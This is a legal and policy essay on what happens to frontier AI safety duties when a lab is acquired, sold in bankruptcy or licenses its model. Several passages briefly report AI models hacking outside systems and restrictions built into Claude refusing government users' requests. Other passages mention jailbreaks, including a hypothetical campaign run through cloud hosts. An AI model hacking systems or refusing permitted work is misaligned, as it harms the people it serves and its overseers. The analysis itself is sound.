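The regulator's published decision omits the sums. Tech Monitor (2024) puts the deal at $650 million and compares it with Amazon's hiring of founders and staff from another start-up, Adept, that June.

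The UK regulator had to decide whether Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. Microsoft argued that it had bought only "bare assets". Employees had resigned and accepted its offers one by one, no minimum number had to join, and Inflection still owned all its products and could license them to anyone. The regulator looked at the substance of the deal rather than its form. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly unless a skilled team keeps developing it, so the team is the core of the business. It concluded that hiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as acquiring an enterprise, even with no other assets, and that the licence strengthened this conclusion. The regulator could therefore review the deal, and it cleared it on 4 September 2024 because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

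That reasoning does not transfer safety obligations to Microsoft. The regulator was applying competition law, where the test is whether a business activity continues under new control. American successor liability usually depends on whether the seller's owners now own part of the buyer and whether the seller has closed. Inflection stayed open under a new chief executive, so by default it kept whatever obligations it had to Pi's users, even though it had lost almost everyone who built the product. The loaned team was to give "ad hoc engineering and technical support", and the published terms do not mention safety work.

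The start-up Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots modelled on fictional or real people. On 2 August 2024 it announced that it was giving Google a non-exclusive licence to its language-model technology and that its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were returning to Google (Cai (2024), in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). Some researchers went with them. Most of the staff stayed, and the general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Bloomberg Tax's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) adds that existing investors had their shares bought out.

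In an announcement quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*, Character.AI promised more resources for "post-training" and new products, built on its own models or other companies'. Developers usually teach models to refuse harmful requests during post-training, so Character.AI kept the work that most directly affects its users' safety. But in the quoted passages, the company describes this work as product development and does not mention who would hold any safety obligations. Families later sued Character.AI and Google over harm to teenagers, and both companies settled in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

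Suppose B licenses M from Lab A and hires 180 of Lab A's 200 employees. Lab A is still the frontier developer, so it must follow its framework and report incidents with its remaining 20 employees. B now employs the people who know M best and, if the licence includes the weights, can run its own copy, but the licence does not make B a frontier developer. B would probably become one within a year or two, since a company that hires such a team presumably intends to train models. Once B began training a model above the threshold, it would have duties for that model, and Lab A would still be responsible for M.

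### Buying the weights from a bankrupt lab

Bankruptcy gives a buyer the most protection. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a court approve a sale of a bankrupt company's property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. Creditors' rights move from the property to the sale money. Such a sale clearly removes mortgages and other security interests, and courts have also used Section 363 to block successor liability. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that American Airlines had bought the assets of TWA, a failed airline, free of TWA employees' discrimination claims.

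The sale order covers only the past, so B would still be liable for its own negligence in running M after the sale. The order also might not bind people who had no chance to object, a problem that also arose in General Motors' bankruptcy. In 2012 a federal court in New York refused to let a 2003 sale order bar the claim of a driver hurt in 2008 by a truck that the bankrupt manufacturer had built long before the sale. The driver could not have known of the claim in 2003. Somebody harmed next year by a flaw that Lab A trained into M would be in a similar position, but they would still need one of the successor liability exceptions to make B pay for Lab A's mistakes.

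The order also cannot exempt B from laws that apply to B, such as consumer protection law, or New York's disclosure rule if that rule covers buyers. But the main frontier duties don't apply to B in the first place, so this limit preserves very few safety obligations.

Lab A could also stop performing some of its contracts, because a bankrupt company can "reject" a contract under which both sides still have obligations. The other party can then claim damages, but it is paid alongside the other unsecured creditors and often receives only a fraction of what it is owed. The Bankruptcy Code lets a licensee of intellectual property keep using what it licensed, but not insist on maintenance. A hospital running its own copy of M could probably keep the copy but lose the safety updates.

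Suppose Lab A owes lenders $900 million, secured on all its property, and the court sells M to B for $300 million. The lenders take the $300 million. People with earlier claims against Lab A receive nothing, and the order stops them from pursuing B. Lab A, the only company that owed the main safety duties for M, then closes.

Congress has dealt with a similar problem for personal data. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy promised not to transfer customers' personal information, the court must appoint an independent ombudsman to review any sale that would break the promise. The rule applied when the genetic-testing firm 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025. No equivalent rule covers promises about model safety. A trustee must generally seek the best return for creditors and gives a bidder no credit for having a good safety team. The government can block a foreign buyer on national-security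 grounds, but that review would not cover B if B were American.

There appears to be no reported case of a bankruptcy court selling the weights of a frontier model, so all of this relies on analogies with airlines, trucks and customer lists. At least while a bankruptcy case is open, federal law requires a trustee who runs the business to obey state law. A trustee who kept M's API open to preserve its value would probably also have to maintain Lab A's framework.

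### OpenAI's change of form

OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025 without selling its models. The restructuring is a useful comparison because officials were able to attach safety conditions before allowing it.

A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI since 2015, and the company first proposed to end that control. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, it proposed instead to keep the nonprofit in control and turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general had leverage because the nonprofit held charitable assets. Under Delaware law, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). If OpenAI had been an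 ordinary company like Lab A, neither office would have had this power.

The main safety conditions appear in both the Delaware announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October:

- The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
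- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend all its meetings.

The California memorandum, an agreement between the state and OpenAI, goes further on enforcement. Neither side can end it alone, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter. Delaware's Attorney General secured advance notice of significant changes in governance. Both offices reserve the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The California memorandum covers only its parties, so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it can complain to the Attorney General but probably cannot sue.

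Critics disagreed about its value. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since there was no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business. According to Obsolete, Page Hedley, a former employee who had helped organise a campaign to block the restructuring, still saw "silver linings" in the mission-only rule and the committee's power to stop a release. Both can be right, because the formal powers are strong but most of the people who would have to use them sit on both boards. The conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the corporation's board.

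The conditions would only partly cover a later sale. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell "material assets", which might or might not include the weights of a single model. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, but the list of events that require notice does not include a sale of assets. If OpenAI sold a model outright, the safety committee could oppose the sale but would have no authority over the buyer, which would not be a party to the agreement.

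### What the file leaves out

If B buys only the weights, it gets one part of what kept M safe. xAI's framework, for example, lists three safeguards on its models: training them to decline harmful requests, standing instructions given to the model with each conversation (the "system prompt"), and filters that check queries on topics such as chemical weapons. Only the first is in the weights. xAI also relies on live monitoring, reports from staff and users, named people responsible for each risk, and the ability to cut off an account, none of which come with the weights.

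B would also lack Lab A's test records, so it would not know which dangerous abilities Lab A had looked for, how close M came to a limit, or which jailbreaks had worked. It could repeat the tests, at some expense, but it would have to rediscover the problems that Lab A found by accident. It would have nobody to ask about the earlier work. Even Inflection, which kept its own models, needed to borrow back former employees. The Competition and Markets Authority included shared know-how and established ways of working among the things Microsoft could not have bought separately on the open market.

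A contract could supply much of this:

- *A list of safety assets.* B buys the filters, system prompts, test results, incident log and records of known jailbreaks along with the weights. Lab A may resist if its other models use the same filters, or if its lawyers fear that the test records would help someone sue. Privacy law may limit the transfer of user accounts and logs.
- *People.* Lab A's safety team runs M's monitoring for, say, 12 months while B hires and trains its own. This reverses the arrangement at Inflection, where the buyer lent staff to the seller.
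- *A condition on launch.* B may not offer M to customers until its filters and monitoring pass the tests that Lab A's had to pass.
- *A promise to follow a framework.* B adopts Lab A's framework for M, or one at least as strict, and does not publish the weights without Lab A's consent.
- *Incident reports.* B tells Lab A of serious incidents quickly enough for Lab A to meet any reporting deadline it still has.
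- *Money held back.* An independent agent keeps $200 million of a $2 billion price for two years to pay claims.
- *Later buyers.* B must put the same terms in any contract to resell M.

No AI law requires any of these terms, and B would want a lower price for accepting the stricter ones. The terms would also be harder to enforce than to draft. Once Lab A has been paid, it has little reason to sue B for neglecting M, and if Lab A has dissolved, there may be nobody left to bring a suit. The parties could name a public body as a beneficiary with its own right to enforce the terms. California's Attorney General has a similar power over the OpenAI agreement, as a party to it. Even with such a beneficiary, if B went bankrupt, its trustee could try to reject the contract and sell M to a third company free of the contract's terms.

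## Published safety policies under a new owner

Suppose Lab A has made safety promises in a published frontier framework, an international pledge, and a commitment to the White House. If Company B buys Lab A and the contract doesn't mention these promises, what happens to them depends mainly on who can enforce them.

| Kind of promise | Who can enforce it | If B buys Lab A | If B buys only Model M's weights |
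|---|---|---|---|
| Bare promise | Usually nobody | Lab A can drop it | B has promised nothing |
| Promise that customers rely on | Consumer-protection authorities, some customers | Lab A can usually drop it for the future, but can't mislead people about it | B answers for its own statements |
| Framework required by statute | State attorneys general | Lab A must follow it or publicly change it | B has no such duty unless it is itself a large frontier developer |

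### Bare promises

A contract normally requires each side to give something, and nobody gives a developer anything in return for signing a pledge. Courts sometimes enforce a promise anyway if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. A hospital that chose M because Lab A promised yearly outside testing might be able to show this, but someone who had only read the pledge could not.

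Inflection, the start-up whose staff Microsoft later hired, was one of seven companies that gave voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), included disclosing safety-testing procedures and working towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities.

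Eight months later, almost all of Inflection's team left for Microsoft, but the pledge stayed with Inflection. Microsoft had also signed it, but Inflection's signature would not have bound a buyer that hadn't. In May 2024, after the team had left, Inflection also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Those signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks below thresholds they had set.

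### Promises and deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Breaking a promise is not always deceptive, and the regulator usually has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or kept advertising it after abandoning it.

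The closest precedents concern privacy. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, a senior FTC official wrote to both companies that WhatsApp would have to keep its privacy promises after the sale, and that breaking them could be deceptive or unfair. The letter was a warning, not a ruling. In 2004 the FTC had settled a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and applied the new version to data it already held.

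These precedents apply only partly to safety promises. WhatsApp's and Gateway's customers had already handed over their data and couldn't take it back, but most users of M can stop using it if they dislike the new policy. The hospital has a stronger complaint than those users if it signed a three-year contract because of the promised testing and B's managers cancel the testing after six months.

If B buys only the weights, it is responsible for its own statements about M. Advertising M as "tested under Lab A's framework" would be risky if B had retrained M without testing it again. If B sells M under a new name and makes no safety claims, there may be no deception to pursue.

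### A framework with the force of law

New York's duty to follow a framework works as follows, under section 1421 of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*:

1. A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it.
2. The framework must describe in detail how the developer handles ten topics. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and risks from its own use of its models.
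3. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.
4. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. No official has to approve a change, and the law doesn't define what counts as a good justification for one. The developer must therefore follow whatever framework it currently has.

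California's and New York's laws use almost the same words for the duty to comply, the yearly review and the 30-day rule. They differ mainly in how officials could find out about a breach. New York's new office can make rules requiring more reports, including copies of frameworks. New York's article has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections. Such protections could matter more after a takeover, because outsiders can read a framework but rarely see whether the company follows it.

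A takeover can also make a small lab's voluntary safety framework binding. This happens if the buyer's revenue moves the lab into the large class.

### How B could weaken Lab A's framework

Suppose B completes its purchase of Lab A on 1 March 2027. In its framework, Lab A has promised six weeks of outside testing before each release, and has promised not to release any model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. On 1 April, the directors chosen by B adopt a new version that cuts the testing to one week and allows release of such a model if filters block most dangerous requests. Lab A has until 1 May to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. If it does, the change is probably lawful.

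The law penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own" framework, but it is unclear which version that is in April. If Lab A releases a model on 15 April after one week of testing, it has broken the framework on its website but followed the one its directors adopted. The better reading is that the published version applies until Lab A replaces it, since otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by producing an internal amendment afterwards. But a court might read the 30 days as a grace period.

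B could also move the stricter promises into another document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy since 2023, as a voluntary one. Separating the two can be a sensible way to promise more than the law requires, but it would also let B keep a demanding policy public while accepting a legal duty to follow only the weaker one. The attorney general could reply that the voluntary policy counts too, because New York defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk. No court has decided this.

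Several rules still limit B. Lab A must address all ten topics, so it can't delete its section on outside assessors. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. Customers and journalists could compare that summary with earlier ones.

The ban on misleading statements prohibits Lab A from leaving the old framework online while following a weaker one. It may also cover Lab A's stated reasons for changing the framework. If B cut the testing to save money but Lab A attributed the cut to new research, the attorney general could call that a materially misleading statement about how Lab A manages catastrophic risk. Lab A would have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so the outcome would probably depend on internal emails. Lab A may redact what it publishes to protect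 trade secrets or security if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

The penalties are low for a company of this size. Suppose Lab A's framework promises monitoring that requires 80 people, each costing $500,000 a year. If B cuts the team to 10, it saves $35 million a year. Fines are capped at $3 million for each repeat violation, so B might save money even if the state caught it several times. Bad publicity could cost B more than the fines.

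The penalties also apply only to *large* frontier developers. All frontier developers are forbidden to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the New York article sets no civil penalty for smaller developers that make them. If Lab A sells M and Lab A's revenue later falls below $500 million, the state would have to rely on other law, such as the general ban on deception, to penalize misleading statements by the lab.

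### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks other systems;
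- an internal team that checks the controls and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In October, the administration's AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government could apply the same political pressure to a buyer that never signed the accord.

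Mascellino and Duball list xAI as the signatory, as does Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, although SpaceX had already owned xAI for almost eight months. By December, reports named SpaceX instead. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists it among the companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reports that SpaceX attended the task force's meeting with the signatories.

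SpaceX may have taken on the commitment, or the White House may just be using the parent's name for xAI. Which company is committed matters most for the board committee. A parent usually fills a subsidiary's board with its own people, so a committee of xAI's board would struggle to be independent of SpaceX. A committee of SpaceX's board could at least question the people who set xAI's budget.

The accord could gain legal force indirectly. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and New York requires each framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry consensus best practices". If Lab A wrote the accord's four layers into its framework to meet that requirement, it would be legally required to comply with them, even after B bought it, until Lab A published a change.

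Other promises to the government are secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing. B would have to ask Lab A what it had agreed to. Customers can't rely on a promise they have never seen, which makes a deception claim very hard to bring.

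### No wording for a sale

The published accounts of the accord don't mention any terms covering successors, affiliates, acquired models or the transfer of weights. B could buy M from a signatory without agreeing to any of the four layers, and the signatory would not clearly break the accord by selling.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework appear to have no clause on the sale of the company or of a model. The promises in xAI's framework are in the name of xAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, and not in SpaceX's name. A promise can also last only as long as the company that made it, as with Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models.

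New York's law doesn't require companies to fill this gap, because a change of owner isn't among the ten topics it requires a safety policy to cover. The closest topic is security against "unauthorized modification or transfer" of unreleased weights. But a sale that Lab A's directors approve is authorised, and M's weights are arguably not "unreleased" once M is on the market.

These omissions probably arose because the policies deal with tests and safeguards, and their drafters had no particular reason to think about a sale. A company would also be reluctant to add a clause that might lower its sale price. Still, it would help considerably if Lab A added a sentence or two promising not to transfer M's weights to anyone who had not adopted an equivalent framework. B could amend that promise if it bought the whole company, but not if it was bidding only for the weights.

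### Promises changed without a sale

Developers have weakened their own policies without changing owners. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety policy under which it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that the policy tracks.

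In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. According to Time, the company argued that pausing would do little good while competitors carried on.

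OpenAI and Anthropic announced these changes in new versions of their policies, much as the state laws now require, so publicity alone didn't stop the companies from making them. It is harder to know how often companies depart from a policy without changing it. Basu and Duball both cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models hacked outside systems. The newspaper relied on company emails, which outsiders seldom see.

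A handful of cases is too few to predict how a new owner would behave. B's managers would have the same power to amend the policy as Lab A's old managers had, and would be less attached to promises they didn't write. But B may have paid a high price for Lab A's reputation and not want to damage it.

### The case for flexible promises

There are good reasons to let companies change their policies. Tests go out of date, and researchers discover new dangers. For example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework in September 2025, and a rule that made amendments difficult could have delayed that. Companies might also promise less if they could never withdraw a commitment. Lab A's lawyers would then advise it to promise "appropriate" testing instead of six weeks of testing. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian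 Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the White House accord as a step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

The counterargument is that companies most want to change a promise when keeping it has become expensive, which is when the public most needs it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the risks, because developers' unsafe decisions harm the public. The argument that new knowledge justifies changing a promise is also weaker straight after a takeover, because buying Lab A's shares has usually taught B nothing new about biological weapons.

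The law could let a company tighten its safety policy at once but require, say, 90 days' notice before weakening it, with an outside evaluator's opinion published with the notice. After a sale, the old policy could continue to cover models already on the market until the new owner had gone through that process. US drug regulators already hold a company that acquires an approved medicine to the previous owner's promises.

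This would lead companies to argue over whether replacing one test with another tightened or weakened the policy, and a struggling lab might find it harder to attract a buyer. It also would not affect a sale of the weights alone to a company like B, unless the law required B to adopt a framework.

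## When others run the model under licence

Company B could also license Model M instead of buying it. Lab A would then remain the frontier developer under the state laws and, in most cases, M's provider under the EU's AI Act, so it would keep its duties. Whether it could still perform them depends largely on whose computers run the model.

| | Lab A serves M | A cloud company hosts M | The customer runs M |
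|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the traffic | Lab A | Usually the host, not Lab A | The customer |
| Who can suspend a user | Lab A, or B for its own users | The host, or B for its own users | The customer |
| Who can change the model | Lab A | Lab A supplies a new version and the host installs it | Lab A supplies a new version and the customer decides whether to install it |
| Who is likely to learn of an incident first | Lab A or B | The host or B | The customer |

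### Lab A serves the model

If B sends its requests to Lab A's own servers, Lab A can use all its safeguards. Anthropic's commercial service has three layers of safeguards, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow human values and intentions, live safeguards detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and customers agree to a usage policy that forbids certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

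A single request seldom reveals much, so developers keep some of the traffic to look for patterns of misuse, a practice called abuse monitoring. Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI kept these logs for up to 30 days and Google kept Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days. Anthropic could keep content for up to two years if its filters had flagged it. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some business customers "zero data retention". Filters can still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but the developer can't later look for patterns across a month of them.

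Lab A cannot easily suspend a single user, because its customer is B rather than the person using B's app. If one of B's 100,000 users asks for help making a nerve agent, Lab A can either ask B to act or cut off B's whole account. OpenAI has asked its customers to attach a scrambled identifier for each user, so that it can block one person without shutting down the app.

Lab A also sees only M's inputs and outputs. If B's software acts on M's answer and deletes a hospital's records, B or the hospital will know before Lab A does.

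### A cloud company hosts it

Many businesses get their models from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which already store their data. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation, its model-hosting service, Bedrock, copies each developer's model into accounts the developer cannot access. The developer cannot see prompts or outputs, and Amazon runs automated checks for abuse. Microsoft likewise promised not to pass Azure customers' prompts to OpenAI. It stored them for up to 30 days so its own staff could review suspicious ones, and let approved customers opt out.

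The company that bills customers for a model isn't always the one that runs it. When Microsoft added Claude to its Foundry service in November 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's servers, while Microsoft handled access and billing. Google both develops Gemini and hosts it on its own cloud.

When the developer and the host are different companies, the developer knows the model best but can't see how people use it. Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak to run a hacking campaign from 50 accounts spread over three cloud hosts. Each host sees part of the campaign, while the developer, which might recognise the jailbreak from its own tests, sees none of it.

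The legal duties stay with the developer. The European Commission treats a developer as a model's provider even if it uploads the model to another company's repository. By the same reasoning, Lab A would still be M's provider when M runs on someone else's cloud. It would have to report serious incidents, though it might never hear about them. Neither California's law nor New York's appears to require a host to tell the developer what it sees.

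A hosting contract could fill the gap by requiring the host to tell Lab A about serious misuse within 24 hours, suspend accounts at Lab A's request, and install a safer version within a week. The host would probably resist the first term, because it has sold its service partly on the promise that developers won't see customers' data. As a compromise, it could describe the misuse without sending the customer's text.

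### The customer runs it

Some customers want to run the model on their own machines. Since 2025 Google has sold a version of Gemini for customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection. The best-documented example is Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national-security agencies.

Anthropic told the California court that its part in military deployments ends when it supplies the model, and the government offered no evidence against this. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and it can't "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. A safeguard in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

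The customer does the monitoring, and may do it well. An army, for example, has security staff and strong reasons to catch a soldier who misuses the system. But it won't treat its own policy as misuse, even if the developer has forbidden that use, because the people reading the logs work for the leadership that set the policy.

### Passing the usage rules down

Developers use contracts to try to control uses they can't see. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make business customers responsible for how their own users behave, so if B builds a tutoring app on M, B has to put Lab A's restrictions into its terms for students.

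Enforcement is more complicated when a cloud company hosts the model. On Amazon's service, customers accept the developer's own licence terms. The developer could then sue a customer for breaking them, but would have trouble finding out about the breach. Microsoft applies its own code of conduct to the OpenAI models it sells on Azure. Microsoft can both see a breach and act on it, but OpenAI depends on Microsoft to do so.

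The student at the end of the chain has usually agreed only to B's terms. In practice, a student who breaks them has their account closed rather than being sued. Some restrictions are also very hard to check from the traffic. The same prompt to summarise 1,000 phone records could be part of a billing audit or a surveillance programme.

### What EU law sends down the chain

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires a provider to give documentation to companies building on its model and to keep it up to date, because those companies can't meet their own obligations without understanding what the model can and can't do. Lab A owes this documentation under all three arrangements.

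If B builds a high-risk system, such as job-screening software, it needs more than documentation. Article 25(4) of the AI Act then requires B and its supplier to agree in writing on the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that B needs to comply with the Act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which incorporates a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment explicitly added suppliers of AI models to those who must sign such an agreement. The EU also postponed its high-risk rules, so B will probably not need the agreement before December 2027.

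Suppose B tests its screening tool for bias in March and Lab A replaces the version of M behind its API in April. B's test results may no longer describe its product. A useful agreement would require Lab A to notify B of the change, give B early access to the new version for testing, and disclose M's known weaknesses in reading CVs. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms for suppliers of tools and services, but the parties decide what goes into their agreement.

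It is less clear who has to sign if B gets M through a cloud company. The article covers third parties that supply models or services, so it could apply to both Lab A and the cloud company, although B may have negotiated only with the cloud company. Its exception for free and open-source suppliers doesn't cover general-purpose models.

Lab A must help B, but neither article requires B to tell Lab A how M behaves in B's product. If M rejects every applicant over 50, Lab A may not find out unless the contract requires B to report it.

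The Act has a fuller handover rule for high-risk systems. If B rebrands or substantially modifies such a system, B becomes its provider. The original provider loses that status but must give B adequate technical documentation, tell B about "known limitations and failure modes", and provide access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

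### Leaving out the EU

A developer can also use its contract to avoid becoming a model's provider in the EU. The Commission's guidelines lead to different results in these cases, assuming that nobody has yet supplied M in Europe:

1. Lab A supplies M to B in Germany. Lab A has placed M on the EU market and is its provider.
2. Lab A supplies M to B in Texas, and B sells a product containing M in Germany. Lab A is still the provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer.
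3. The facts are the same as in case 2, but Lab A has excluded M's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including as part of other companies' products. B is the provider.

In the third case, B has all the EU obligations of a provider of a model with systemic risk. It must evaluate M, secure it, report serious incidents, document how it was trained, and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. B probably could not comply without Lab A's help, which it would have to request while breaking Lab A's licence. The rule therefore does more to deter B from bringing M to Europe than to transfer duties to it.

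The exclusion has to be real. If Lab A serves M through its own API, it can see that B's product has 200,000 users in Germany. A regulator could reasonably argue that the exclusion is not unequivocal if Lab A knows this and keeps billing B. The guidelines don't cover that case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An exclusion also wouldn't help Lab A in the main example, because it has already sold M in Europe.

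Two companies that publish their weights have used such clauses since 2024, before the guidelines existed. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models applies only in a territory that excludes the EU and, in later versions, Britain and South Korea. It forbids using the models or their outputs anywhere else. That looks like a clear exclusion, although people in Europe may still be able to download the files if they ignore the licence.

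Meta's terms for Llama 4 deny a licence to people living in the EU and to companies with their main place of business there, but the restriction doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the model. A Texan company could therefore build a product on Llama 4 and sell it in Germany without breaking this clause. Because the terms allow such sales, Meta would probably remain the model's provider.

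### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerns a usage rule that Anthropic could not technically enforce. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, partly through contractors who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. The military version of the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without human control.

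The Pentagon accepted those limits for more than a year. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws.

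#### The arguments

Anthropic limited the use of Claude for autonomous killing because it considered the model too unreliable, and an error could kill soldiers or civilians. It also limited surveillance, arguing that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans, so requiring uses to be "lawful" was too weak a test. It accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

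The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, made the security case in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" and that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He later told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies that the company ever asked for a role in approving operations.

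In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, makes a version of the Pentagon's argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. Thayer argues that a vital supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander may hesitate to rely on a tool if its maker could object to the mission. This argument is better than the one about sabotage because it would hold even if Anthropic had no access to the deployed model.

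It is less clear that this uncertainty justified the label. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the law for covert attacks by hostile actors, citing the Russian software firm Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei as examples. The law defines the risk as one that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Openly refusing a contract term doesn't obviously fit that definition.

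#### The rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had retreated from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining reason was its distrust of Anthropic, which rested largely on the company's public criticism. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair process, and that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

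On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (quoted in Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

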